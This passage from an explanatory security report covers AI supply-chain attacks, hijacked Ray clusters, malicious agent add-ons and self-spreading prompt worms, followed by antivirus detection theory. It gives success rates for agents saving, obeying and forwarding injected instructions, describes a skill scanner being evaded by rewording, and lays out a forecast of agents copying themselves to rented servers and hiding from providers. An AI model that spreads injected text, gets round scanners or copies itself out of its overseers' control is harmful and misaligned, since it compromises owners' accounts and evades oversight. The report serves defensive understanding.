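LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, and the malicious versions had about 780, so PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of all installations took the newest version. Most of the others had chosen a specific version in advance. A developer can do this with a lock file, which lists the exact version of each package along with a checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents. If the contents change, the checksum no longer matches and the installer refuses the package.

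As another defence, developers can set their installer to ignore any release less than, say, three days old, by which time somebody may have noticed that it is malicious. Three days would have been long enough for LiteLLM and for Telnyx, another package the same attackers poisoned, whose malicious release was online for 3 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI was already introducing such a delay when Mini Shai-Hulud struck. The two infected devices did not yet have the new settings, which the company says would have prevented the download.

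This is good evidence that waiting works against attacks that people notice quickly. But researchers took three days to detect the second Shai-Hulud wave, so a three-day delay might not have kept out its earliest packages. Waiting also works partly because other people install new releases right away and report problems. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users, and if everyone waited, PyPI would have to rely more on researchers who examine new releases.

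The delay also holds up security patches, which is dangerous when attackers can exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. PyPI therefore recommends exempting these patches, and two common update tools do so by default.

### AI servers left open to the internet

Training or running a large model often takes a cluster of machines working together, and Ray is a free program that divides the work among them. It has to run whatever code its users send it, and its developers expected owners to keep it on a closed network. Ray did not check who was sending the code until November 2025, as Saglam (2025) acknowledged on behalf of Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. Anyone who could reach a Ray cluster could therefore take it over by sending it code.

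Criminals had been breaking into open computing clusters since at least late 2023. The security company Oligo named these attacks ShadowRay, and its report *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a larger campaign by a different group. The attackers used the clusters' processors to mine cryptocurrency, often using only about 60% of the capacity to avoid being noticed. They also shut down rival criminals' mining programs. Infected clusters searched for other open clusters, so the campaign spread much as a worm does. One cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

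Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of their first report. Far fewer were victims. Some were honeypots, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised.

The attackers could see the programs, data, models and user requests on the machines they controlled, and they stole database passwords. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers could have stolen models, but do not report that any were stolen. People who break in to mine cryptocurrency may have no use for the weights. Still, the campaign shows that ordinary criminals can reach a company's private models if it leaves a cluster open.

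Removing the attackers' accounts did little to stop them. They distributed their malware through GitLab until it closed their account on 5 November 2025, and then moved to GitHub. GitHub closed the new account on 17 November, and they had another within two hours.

Ray's developers did not regard the open access as a flaw, so they never released a patch that closed it by default. Version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, added an option to require a secret token with every request, which stops strangers from running code. In August 2026 owners still had to turn this option on themselves, according to Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*. Owners who leave a cluster open by mistake are the least likely to do that. Ollama has the same problem because it has no password by default.

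Even copies of Ray kept off the public internet could sometimes be attacked. The same version fixed a second flaw, which let a malicious web page send commands through a developer's browser to a copy of Ray running on the same computer. A firewall that blocks incoming connections does not stop this, because the developer's browser makes the connection. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix. Saglam argues that the token would also have blocked this attack, since the web page could not read or guess it.

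### Malicious add-ons for AI agents

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their messages, files and accounts. They can extend it with add-ons called skills, which anyone can publish on a marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026 the security company Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it examined were malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 335 of these had instructions telling users to first install an extra program, which was Atomic Stealer, malware that steals data from Macs. This is the same trick other trojans use, and it works even if the AI agent does nothing wrong.

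By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. Malicious skills had fallen from 12% of the marketplace to just under 8%, but their number had more than doubled. Some of the new ones posed as security scanners, so users trying to protect themselves could install malware.

A separate audit, *ClawdPwned*, classified only 49 of 2,556 skills (about 2%) as likely malicious. The two audits may have examined the marketplace at different times or used different criteria, so the true share is uncertain. Neither count shows how many people installed the skills.

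Koi adds the malicious skills it finds to a checking tool called Clawdex. This helps against known malicious skills, but attackers can publish new ones quickly, as the February figures show. It is safer to install few skills and to refuse any that require an unfamiliar program.

### Why an agent makes an infection worse

Malware on an ordinary computer can already steal saved passwords and read files. An AI agent gives it more to steal, because the agent needs standing access to many services to be useful. Someone who asks an agent to answer email, fix code and manage cloud servers has to give it keys to all three, and the agent usually stores them where it can use them without asking. Malware that copies these keys can often get into the accounts without a password or a second login check, because the owner completed those steps when setting up the agent.

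Malware can also use the agent itself, as QUIETVAULT did with its victims' AI tools. The three Hugging Face models aimed at coding agents relied on the same kind of access. An agent with permission to run commands may run a strange one immediately, whereas a person who sees it in a chat window has to decide to run it. Such commands can also be harder to detect, because coding agents routinely run commands.

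Stolen AI keys are also valuable in themselves, because attackers can run further attacks at the victim's expense, as some ARTEX users did.

Owners can limit the damage by giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task, using keys that expire quickly, and requiring a person's approval before it publishes code or spends money. These limits make the agent less convenient, and people who have to approve many requests may stop reading them. But restricting access helps when other defences fail. At OpenAI, the malware took secrets only from some of the code repositories that the two employees could open, and the company found no sign that it had got any further.

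## Can text spread between AI agents like a virus?

Researchers have repeatedly made text spread between AI agents in laboratory experiments. An agent reads a message, follows an instruction hidden in it and sends the same instruction to other agents, which do the same. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had followed the instructions in such messages. It had seen no such messages in a real attack or anywhere outside its training environments, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026).

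A prompt worm of this kind is text that uses the model and permissions each agent already has. It needs no software flaw and, unlike the Toronto worm, does not carry its own model.

### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

A language model receives everything as one stream of text. When someone asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, the software running the model combines the owner's standing instructions, the request and the messages, and the model predicts what should come next. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the owner's instructions more weight. This makes the model likely to obey the right person but doesn't guarantee that it will. An ordinary email program only displays a message, but a model may follow instructions written in it.

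OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing, in which a message tricks a person. In December 2025, the company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* says this is because models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

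A model cannot ignore every instruction in outside material, because users often want it to follow some of them. For example, a user may ask an assistant to fill in a form by following the instructions in a colleague's email. The assistant then has to judge which of the email's instructions serve the request, and an attacker can write a message that misleads it.

### From an injection to a worm

Most prompt injections affect only one agent. For the text to spread, an agent has to act on it, keep it and pass it on.

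Suppose Anna receives an email that ends with an instruction for every email assistant to copy that instruction into its replies. Her assistant treats it as a formatting rule. The email stays in her mailbox, which the assistant searches whenever it drafts a message. The next day, she asks it to answer Ben. It finds the old email and copies the instruction into the reply, so Ben's assistant now has it too.

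The line stops spreading if Anna deletes it before sending, or if Ben has no assistant. For the line to keep spreading, each assistant that obeys it must lead, on average, to more than one new assistant obeying it. If Anna writes to ten people, three of whom have assistants, and one of those assistants obeys the line, it only just sustains itself.

OpenAI found one simple injection in an email. A user had asked an agent to answer the email and book a training session. The email asked for replies in Spanish that quoted the whole message, and the agent complied, so its reply carried the same request to the next reader.

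### Morris II

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) gave the first demonstration, using email assistants, and named the worm Morris II after the worm of 1988. Each assistant stored every incoming message. Before writing an email, it searched the stored messages for relevant ones and gave them to the model, a common technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The worm's text therefore stayed in the archive until a search retrieved it. The text also contained instructions for the model to copy private details from the other retrieved emails into its reply, so each affected assistant leaked its owner's data to whoever it was writing to.

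Cohen and colleagues tested the attack with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). About one in five of the emails the model generated compromised a new assistant. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. But the assistant has to store and retrieve messages automatically, and the researchers tested only an application they had written.

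*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced the Morris II attack with newer open-weight models, including Falcon3 from December 2024. Those models are now old too, so Morris II matters mainly as proof that the mechanism works.

### AgentWorm

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a prompt worm on OpenClaw, the assistant whose add-on marketplace was filled with ordinary malware by criminals. OpenClaw keeps its instructions in text files, which it reads at the start of each session and can edit. Text that gets into these files looks to the model like part of its owner's instructions.

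An infected agent spread the worm to a new agent by sharing a link to a web page, recommending an add-on, or sending the full text in a message. Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the new agent saved the text in its instruction file, carried out a harmful task after a restart and passed the text on during a later, routine conversation. They ran 2,250 trials with five models, and 63% succeeded.

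| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

Add-ons worked best, probably because they normally come with setup instructions for the agent to follow. The worm could try each target up to three times, with up to eight messages per attempt. On the first attempt alone, the average success rate was 46%.

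No agent removed the text after saving it. In a separate test, all 90 infected agents still had the text after five restarts, whereas a single restart cleared Mirai from a camera.

The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when the agents recommended an add-on and 4.1 when they shared a link. When they had to write the text out again, the average fell to 3.0, because each model rephrased it a little and firm orders turned into vague suggestions.

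Zhang and colleagues used these rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others per round, so even at Kimi's 40% success rate, it would infect two more each round. The projection depends heavily on the number of contacts. With only one contact per round, and owners cleaning half of the infected agents each round, the projected outbreak died out. The researchers expect slower spread in practice because real channels carry other messages and people may notice a strange request.

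Hermes Agent, a program developed separately from OpenClaw, has the same weakness. An adapted version of the add-on attack succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans add-ons before installing them, and the scanner blocked the original version every time, but the researchers reworded it until it passed.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) got text to spread over three hops on each of three agent programs, whose names they withheld, and also from one program to another. An agent that could only handle files and send messages passed the text to one that could run commands, which then did what the attacker wanted. A company therefore can't protect its most powerful agent just by keeping strangers from writing to it. The two models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but both are small and outdated.

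### Ideas that change as they spread

Agents can also pass on an idea in their own words. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared programming project and gave one of them a belief to spread. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers had a language model write many versions of each message and kept refining the ones that spread best.

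Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones. The AI supremacy message spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted it completely. Even the Gemini agents rarely took serious action. They tried to probe the cloud system they were running on in one trial out of 20, though they more often wrote files to keep the message going.

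In a second experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Some messages remained mostly intact after ten such exchanges. Others kept spreading but lost their original meaning. An appeal for AI rights became general advice to take other minds seriously, and a message about American dominance became a note about the type of computer the agents ran on.

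This drift is a problem for an attacker who wants something specific done. The best fix the refinement process found was to demand exact copying, an instruction Gemini often followed. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the overall risk "real but currently limited", because the messages took effort to construct and often failed when the model or setting changed.

### What has happened on real networks

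Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew tens of thousands of them at its peak in early 2026. The agents read each other's posts, and many could act on their owners' computers, so the site seemed well suited to a prompt worm. Observers often could not tell whether an agent had written a post unprompted, its owner had told it what to write, or a person had faked it. A phrase or theme in many posts is therefore weak evidence that agents were passing it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite Moltbook as a reason to study such spread, but their results come from simulated networks.

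OpenAI's examples come from training. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI discovered the problem in June 2026 while using GPT-Red, a model it built to attack its other models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI observed no effects beyond simulated actions. In the most elaborate example, GPT-5.5 was both attacker and target. Running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, it found an injection that led the target through a series of messages on the workplace chat service Slack, which gradually drew the target away from its user's task and got it to forward the injection.

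*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveyed 36 prompt-based attacks and classified three as worms. One of them, a demonstration called AgentHopper, spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories.

In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), the security writer Daniel Miessler speculated that attackers may already be collecting email addresses and waiting until most people let an AI read their mail. He presents no evidence of this, but he is right that such a worm needs enough connected assistants to spread. As long as few people let an agent both read and send messages unsupervised, most copies of the worm would reach inboxes where no agent could pass them on.

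### Agents that copy themselves

In early 2026, as OpenClaw became popular, some writers on AI safety warned of "personality self-replicators", agents that would set up new agents of their own rather than take over other people's, as a prompt worm does. Such an agent would rent a server, download the free agent software and copy over the few text files that define its character, memory and goals.

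These files come to about 50 kilobytes. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter, or 20 million times as much. Copying the files takes a moment and needs no break-in, so an agent could do it with far less skill than it would need to copy a model's weights. Selection might then favor files that spread well, since copies often differ slightly and those better at spreading would leave more copies.

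But the new agent has no model of its own. It sends its requests to an AI company, runs on a hosting company's server and has to pay both. Either company can cut it off, and in early 2026 only a few AI companies had models good enough to keep an agent going on long tasks. Some users also found OpenClaw too passive for this because their agents kept asking for permission.

The agent could respond by switching to another provider, hiding what it was doing or earning money through scams. As open-weight models improve, it could also run one itself, which would make it hard to distinguish from an AI system that copies its own weights. Even the effects of police action may not last. Authorities from eight countries shut down the Emotet botnet in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

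This argument is a forecast, and its proponents expect the early harm to resemble that of computer viruses, such as fraud, spam and wasted computing power. Copying the files is easy, but it's much less certain that such an agent could pay its bills and stay unnoticed for long.

### How prompt worms differ from ordinary worms

A prompt worm can spread only when an agent reads something. Many agents wake on a schedule to check for work, and Zha and Wang conclude that the time between checks mainly determines how fast the text spreads. If every infected agent infects two others each time it wakes, as in the projection for Kimi, the total triples each round and passes 40,000 in about ten rounds. If the agents wake every half hour, that would take five hours. By comparison, Slammer took minutes to spread and the Toronto worm took days. The five-hour figure assumes that every agent keeps meeting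 new ones, so a real outbreak would be slower.

The text is hard to detect because it contains no program code and the agent only does things it has permission to do. A model may also reword the text each time it spreads, so a search for one fixed phrase would miss later copies. But rewording also weakens the worm, as the shorter AgentWorm chains show. An attacker can avoid this by spreading a link or an add-on, but then every infection depends on one page or marketplace entry, which its host can remove.

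There is also no patch like the one for the flaw WannaCry used. An owner has to find and delete the injected text in every file, message archive and memory the agent uses, because one missed copy can start the infection again. Stopping the spread could be easier in one respect, though, because an AI company can filter a known injection or update its model for all customers at once, whereas in 2017 every hospital had to install the WannaCry patch itself. Owners who run open-weight models would still have to act on their own.

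### Defences and their costs

Training against attacks makes models harder to fool. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. OpenAI now also trains against attacks that copy themselves. But a lower failure rate does not protect against an attacker who can keep trying, and AgentWorm's retries show how much repeated attempts help.

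Written warnings take almost no effort to add, but their results vary. In *Mind Viruses*, a brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Against AgentWorm, general advice to be careful lowered the worm's success rate only from 65% to 55%. Telling agents to treat outside text as data brought it to 53%, and explicitly forbidding them to change their instruction files brought it to 37%. The worm's text often ended up in the same file as the warning, and the models tended to follow whichever gave the more concrete steps.

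A stricter separation of data from instructions could not rely on the model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping messages from outsiders in an untrusted zone, where another component screens them first. Screening adds work to every message, and an attacker may learn to fool it. The programmer Simon Willison describes a study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers got past published defences by adapting their attacks to them.

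Cohen and colleagues built a filter that detects copying by comparing the text going into the model with the text coming out. It blocks the output if the two are too similar. In their tests, it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. At that rate, an office whose assistants write 10,000 harmless emails a day would get about 150 false alarms daily.

Another approach accepts that a model may be fooled and limits what it can do afterwards. Zha and Wang's system marks an agent as contaminated once it has read outside text, then blocks it from sending messages, running commands or changing lasting files. While an agent still has these powers, the system also stops it from rereading any file that contaminated text has reached. The system stopped every attack they tried on one agent program. They also offer a mathematical proof that it works, provided it tracks every file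 that contaminated text reaches and nothing clears the marks by mistake.

They report that normal work continued, but the rule seems restrictive for an email assistant, whose job is to read outside text and reply to it. Someone would have to approve the replies or relax the rule. Meta's looser "Agents Rule of Two" allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three abilities: handling untrusted text, reaching private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside. This helps against data theft, but an agent without access to private data may still read strangers' messages and send its own, which is enough to spread a prompt worm. Meta later changed its label for such combinations from "safe" to "lower risk", according to Willison.

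OpenClaw has a setting that stopped AgentWorm completely. It runs the agent's tools in a sandbox and discards any file changes when the session ends, so the worm's text does not survive. This also erases useful changes to the agent's instructions. The sandbox may not stop an agent from forwarding a message during the same session. In Zha and Wang's tests, an agent that could not write files still passed the text on. A more familiar setting, which restricts the commands an agent may run, blocked AgentWorm's harmful tasks but barely affected its spread.

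Few owners seem to turn on the sandbox or restrict commands. Zhang and colleagues found 50 configuration files on GitHub from backups or active installations, and none used either setting. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but many of them had set up a login for their agent, so they had thought about security. A login controls who can connect to the agent but doesn't affect what the agent reads.

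Human approval can stop a worm when an agent tries to save or send its text, if the person recognises it. One OpenClaw user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then lowered the protection. Another found that permanently approving one harmless command had also approved the program that runs all other commands. Requiring approval only for changes to an agent's instruction files would take much less time, because such changes are rarer than emails. It would also block the step that let AgentWorm survive a restart.

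## How does antivirus software work, and what can it not do?

Antivirus software checks the files and running programs on a machine and blocks those it classifies as malicious. Current products stop nearly all the widespread malware that independent laboratories test them on, but do worse against attacks built for a particular target. Fred Cohen proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that no program can identify every virus without making mistakes. In everyday use, the need to avoid false alarms limits antivirus software more than this proof does, because people won't keep a product that constantly blocks harmless programs.

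### From signatures to behaviour

Early antivirus programs searched files for signatures, which are patterns of bytes taken from known malware. An analyst studies a captured sample, picks a stretch of code that harmless programs do not contain, and sends it to customers as an update. Searching for a fixed pattern is fast, and a well-chosen signature rarely flags a harmless file. But analysts cannot write a signature until someone finds the malware, so the first victims have no protection.

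Cohen illustrated another weakness with a toy virus whose first line was always 1234567. A computer could refuse to run any program that began with that line, but the attacker only had to change it to 123456. Virus writers later automated such changes. Diomidis Spinellis (2003) describes how they encrypted the body of the virus with a different key in each copy, then also varied the part that decrypted it, and eventually made the virus rewrite all its code each time it spread.

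The more a virus changes, the fewer fixed bytes are left for a signature, and short signatures cause false alarms. Spinellis pointed out that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music is likely to contain any four-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns and 18 billion places on the disk for one to start, so a given pattern should appear about four times by chance. An eight-byte pattern would have about one chance in a billion of appearing.

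To catch malware that has no signature, antivirus makers added general rules, called heuristics, about suspicious features. A product might add points if most of a file is encrypted and more points if it contains code for changing other programs, then block any file whose total exceeds a threshold. This catches many new variants of old malware, but it can also block harmless programs that have the same features. Some software makers encrypt their code to prevent copying, and every installer changes other programs. Attackers can also buy the product and adjust their malware until it passes. Cohen had already warned that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it.

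An encrypted file reveals little until it runs. Antivirus makers therefore began running suspicious programs in a sandbox, where they could do no harm, and recording what they did. Encrypted malware has to decrypt itself to work, so the antivirus software can examine the hidden code once the malware is running. But a sandbox shows only what a program does in one short run. Malware that waits for a certain date or a particular company's network may do nothing suspicious in that time. Some malware checks whether someone is studying it, which may have been the purpose of WannaCry's web address check.

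As new files became too numerous for analysts to examine, antivirus makers turned to machine-learned classifiers. They train a classifier on a large collection of files already labelled harmless or malicious, and it learns which combinations of features are typical of each group. It then scores each new file by how closely it resembles the malicious ones. A classifier can use combinations that no analyst would have thought to write down as a rule, so it recognises many new variants. It is less reliable on malware unlike anything in its training collection. An attacker may also be able to lower a file's score without changing the harmful part, because the classifier learns what malware usually looks like rather than what makes it harmful.

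Antivirus products also watch what programs do as they run, as endpoint detection does. If a program starts encrypting hundreds of documents a minute, the product can stop it and restore the files, whatever the program's file looked like. This also works against malware that runs only in memory and leaves no file to scan. But the product can't react until the program does something, and by then the program may have done some damage. Many harmful actions are also hard to tell from legitimate ones, because backup programs read every file and administrators log in to many machines. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may do nothing unusual.

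Current products combine these methods and also look files up on the maker's servers, which hold newer information than the user's machine. Keeping some detection rules on those servers makes the rules harder for attackers to study.

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) shows how much the combination helps. In March 2026 the laboratory tested 20 home products on 10,000 recent malware samples. On average, scanning detected 91.2% of the samples without an internet connection and 96.8% with one. After the testers ran the samples that the scans had missed, the products had stopped an average of 99.79% of all the samples. The average product therefore missed about 320 samples when scanning but stopped about 300 of them once they ran. Some products depend heavily on these later steps. Panda's, for example, detected only 56.1% of the samples offline but stopped 99.17% in the end.

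### Cohen's proof

Suppose that a perfect virus detector exists. Given any program, it always answers either "virus" or "harmless", and it is always right. A virus here is a program that can infect other programs with a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. An attacker could then write a program with a copy of the detector inside it, which works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on itself.
2. If the answer is "virus", it stops and does nothing.
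3. If the answer is "harmless", it infects another program.

If the detector labels the program a virus, the program never spreads, so it is not a virus and the detector is wrong. If the detector labels it harmless, the program spreads, so the detector is wrong again. A detector that never returns a result has also failed. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist. Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

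The proof applies to any detector, whether it is a signature scanner, a sandbox or an AI model that reads code, so better technology cannot get around it. But it shows only that each detector fails on some program. To write that program deliberately, an attacker needs a copy of the detector, which is harder to get if part of it runs on the maker's servers.

Cohen argued that watching behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. His example was a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into code a machine can run. A compiler can compile a new version of itself, which makes it a virus under his definition, but it does so only when someone gives it the right input. To predict whether it will spread, a detector would have to analyse the input, which is as hard as analysing a program. The example depends on a very broad definition, since nobody would want antivirus software to block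 compilers, but it shows that copying is not harmful in itself. Whether a program is malware depends partly on what the machine's owner wants, which a detector can't determine from the code.

Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) brought these results to a journal readership. The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. It sets no minimum error rate, so a detector could still be right about every program that anyone has run. It also allows a detector that makes only one kind of mistake. For example, a detector that flags every program misses no viruses, though it is useless. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms, and even some missed viruses, to catch a large number of viruses. He also noted that every virus can be caught by some detector, though every detector can be evaded by some virus.

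### Viruses that are hard to recognise even when known

For each detector, Cohen's proof builds a different program that it misclassifies. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) describes a single virus that no detector can recognise without error, even if the detector's makers have a sample of the virus and understand it completely.

Each copy of this virus contains a small test and spreads only if the result is negative. When it spreads, it replaces the test in the new copy with a random program. That program could be any detector written to recognise this virus, so in one possible copy the test runs that detector on the copy itself. The detector is wrong about this copy either way: if it identifies the copy as the virus, the copy stops and so is not a virus, and if it passes the copy, the copy spreads. Chess and White show that the result still holds if the detector is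 allowed to confuse this virus with other viruses.

Chess and White did not think their virus was a practical threat. Most copies would not work, because almost any random program would be useless as a test. The detector's mistake would also do little harm, since no user would complain about a false alarm on a program that would have spread if the detector had not flagged it. They concluded that a program could probably detect even this virus well enough for practical purposes. But their result shows that having a sample of a virus doesn't guarantee that anyone can write a detector for it with no false alarms. They add that Cohen's theorem lets people dismiss, without studying it, any claim that a product detects all viruses, known and unknown.

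Real antivirus software has an easier task because it mostly looks for known viruses of limited length on a known type of machine. Spinellis proved that even this task is NP-complete if the virus can change its form. Nobody knows a method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case. Such a method for one would lead to fast methods for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

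Spinellis's proof uses one of the best-known problems in the group, deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, "(A or B) and not A" is true only if A is false and B is true. His virus carries such a formula, a counter and a marker. Each new copy tries the next combination of values, and the marker changes permanently to "yes" once one works.

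Suppose a detector receives a program with the same formula, a counter showing that all combinations have been tried, and a marker that reads "yes". This program is a descendant of the original virus only if some combination makes the formula true. A detector that always answered correctly and quickly would therefore also solve the formula problem quickly. Two variables have four combinations, but 50 have about 10^15, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 36 years. Better methods solve many such formulas much faster, but no known method is fast for all of them.

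This difficulty also disappears if the detector is allowed to make some mistakes. Spinellis noted that it could ignore the marker and the counter and flag every program that has the rest of the virus's code. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the length of the file. The detector would wrongly flag some programs that look like the virus but are not descended from it, though hardly anyone would have such a program on their computer. Spinellis also asked whether viruses might eventually vary so much that scanners would have to either miss them or flag many legitimate files.

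### Why false alarms limit detection

A detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because malicious files are rare. Suppose a company has a million files, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It finds 99 malicious files and flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Of the roughly 1,100 alarms, only 99, or 9%, are real.

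If the maker set the detector to catch all 100 malicious files and this raised the false-alarm rate to 1%, the company would get about 10,000 false alarms. It would have to deal with 9,000 more false alarms to find one more malicious file. If the product removes flagged files automatically, any of these false alarms could stop a program that people need. AV-Comparatives notes that false alarms can cause as much trouble as a real infection. In its *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025), the laboratory adds that people who see many unnecessary warnings eventually ignore a real one.

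The same detector is much more useful where malware is common. If 10,000 of the million files were malicious, the detector would raise 9,900 real alarms and 990 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be real. A product can therefore be stricter with attachments from unknown senders than with programs that have been on a computer for years.

A second check also reduces false alarms. Suppose that a slower analysis of the 1,100 flagged files clears 99% of the harmless ones but mistakenly clears 10% of the malicious ones. About 99 alarms remain, of which 89 are real, but the company now misses 11 malicious files instead of one.

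AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) notes that no product is immune to false alarms. All 20 products in the March 2026 test raised some, from two for Kaspersky's to 54 for Panda's. Products that raised more false alarms did not generally protect better. Panda's missed 83 of the 10,000 malware samples, while Kaspersky's missed three. A better product can keep both false alarms and missed malware low, and makers face a trade-off between the two mainly when they decide how strict to make an existing product.

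Three products that use Avira's scanning engine provide weak evidence of this trade-off. F-Secure and TotalAV each missed two samples and raised 19 false alarms, while Fortect missed five and raised ten. All three had identical scores for scanning alone. The difference of three missed samples is too small to prove much, but it is in the expected direction.

Antivirus makers also have a commercial reason not to flag files too readily, because AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award if it raises too many false alarms. F-Secure's and TotalAV's products gave the best protection of the 20 tested but missed the top award because of false alarms, while Fortect's received it despite protecting less well.

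### What the test scores measure

By these tests, even free products protect well against common malware. Microsoft Defender, which comes with Windows, missed seven of the 10,000 samples in March 2026 and raised three false alarms. Trend Micro's product missed 91 samples, the most of any product tested.

Another laboratory, AVLab, reports similar scores in *Recent Results in March 2026* (2026), where 11 products stopped an average of 100% of 334 samples. When scores are this high, a few samples can decide which product comes first.

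Antivirus products are also less varied than their number suggests. Ten of the 20 in the March test use one of three scanning engines, made by Avast, Avira and Bitdefender. Malware that gets past one of these engines therefore has a good chance of getting past the scans of several products, although the products' other layers of protection may still stop it.

These scores overstate how well the products protect against new malware. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples for its March test at the beginning of February and gave every product its latest updates. The makers therefore had about a month to find the samples and prepare for them, but they have no such time when malware attacks someone on the day it appears. Fresher samples would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a laboratory can only test malware that someone has already recognised as malicious. Malware that every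 product misses may go unnoticed for a long time, and it does not lower any product's score until someone finds it.

Laboratories also choose malware that many people are likely to encounter. AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test* (2026), which covers 200 malicious web addresses, warns that a perfect score only means that a product blocked all the "widespread malicious samples used in a test". The testers used fully updated computers and discarded many malicious pages because they relied on flaws that had already been patched. The test therefore left out attacks that people with out-of-date software face. SE Labs, another laboratory, included targeted attacks in its tests for the second quarter of 2026, but these used "well established techniques", according to its statement in *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), published by AMTSO, an organisation that sets standards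 for such tests.

In 2026, AV-Comparatives began removing some of the oldest samples that every product detected, which makes its tests slightly harder.

AV-Comparatives' test of targeted attacks gives a better idea of how well products stop unfamiliar malware. In September and October 2025, the testers prepared 15 attacks, partly with publicly available tools, and tried them on eight home products. An attack succeeded if it gave the attacker a stable remote connection to the computer. Bitdefender's and ESET's products stopped all 15, five others stopped 13 each, and Avira's stopped 12.

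Each of the eight products faced 15 targeted attacks, and together they failed to stop 13 of the 120, or 11%. In the March 2026 test of 10,000 common samples, the average product missed 0.2%. The gap is large even for products that do extremely well in the ordinary tests. Kaspersky's product missed only three of the common samples but two of the 15 targeted attacks. Fifteen attacks are too few for a precise rate, and the testers designed them to be difficult.

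The average for all home products would probably be worse, because AV-Comparatives let makers decline to take part, and the eight products tested were those whose makers were confident enough to accept. The laboratory says many home products do not protect effectively against attacks of this kind. It gives an award to any product that stops at least five of the 15 attacks without blocking legitimate functions.

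Business products do not always pass harder tests either. PR Newswire's *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reported in September that 11 of 14 products passed AV-Comparatives' endpoint prevention and response test, which follows an attack through several stages.

AV-Comparatives expects that antivirus makers have since dealt with many of the attacks their products missed in 2025. Attackers can adapt too, as a Russian group did when it used AI agents to rebuild its malware.

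## How must antivirus practice change when malware can rewrite itself?

A signature taken from one victim protects the next only if both received the same code. If malware changes with every copy, antivirus makers have to judge programs more by what they do, examine unfamiliar files faster, and let their products act before a person has reviewed the threat. Acting faster is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update to one security product disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines.

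### What a language model adds

Viruses have altered their own code since about 1990. Many carried a mutation engine, which changed the code according to fixed rules. An analyst who captured such a virus also captured its engine and could work out which changes it could make. Virus writers shared engines, so analysts who learned to recognise one engine could detect many viruses.

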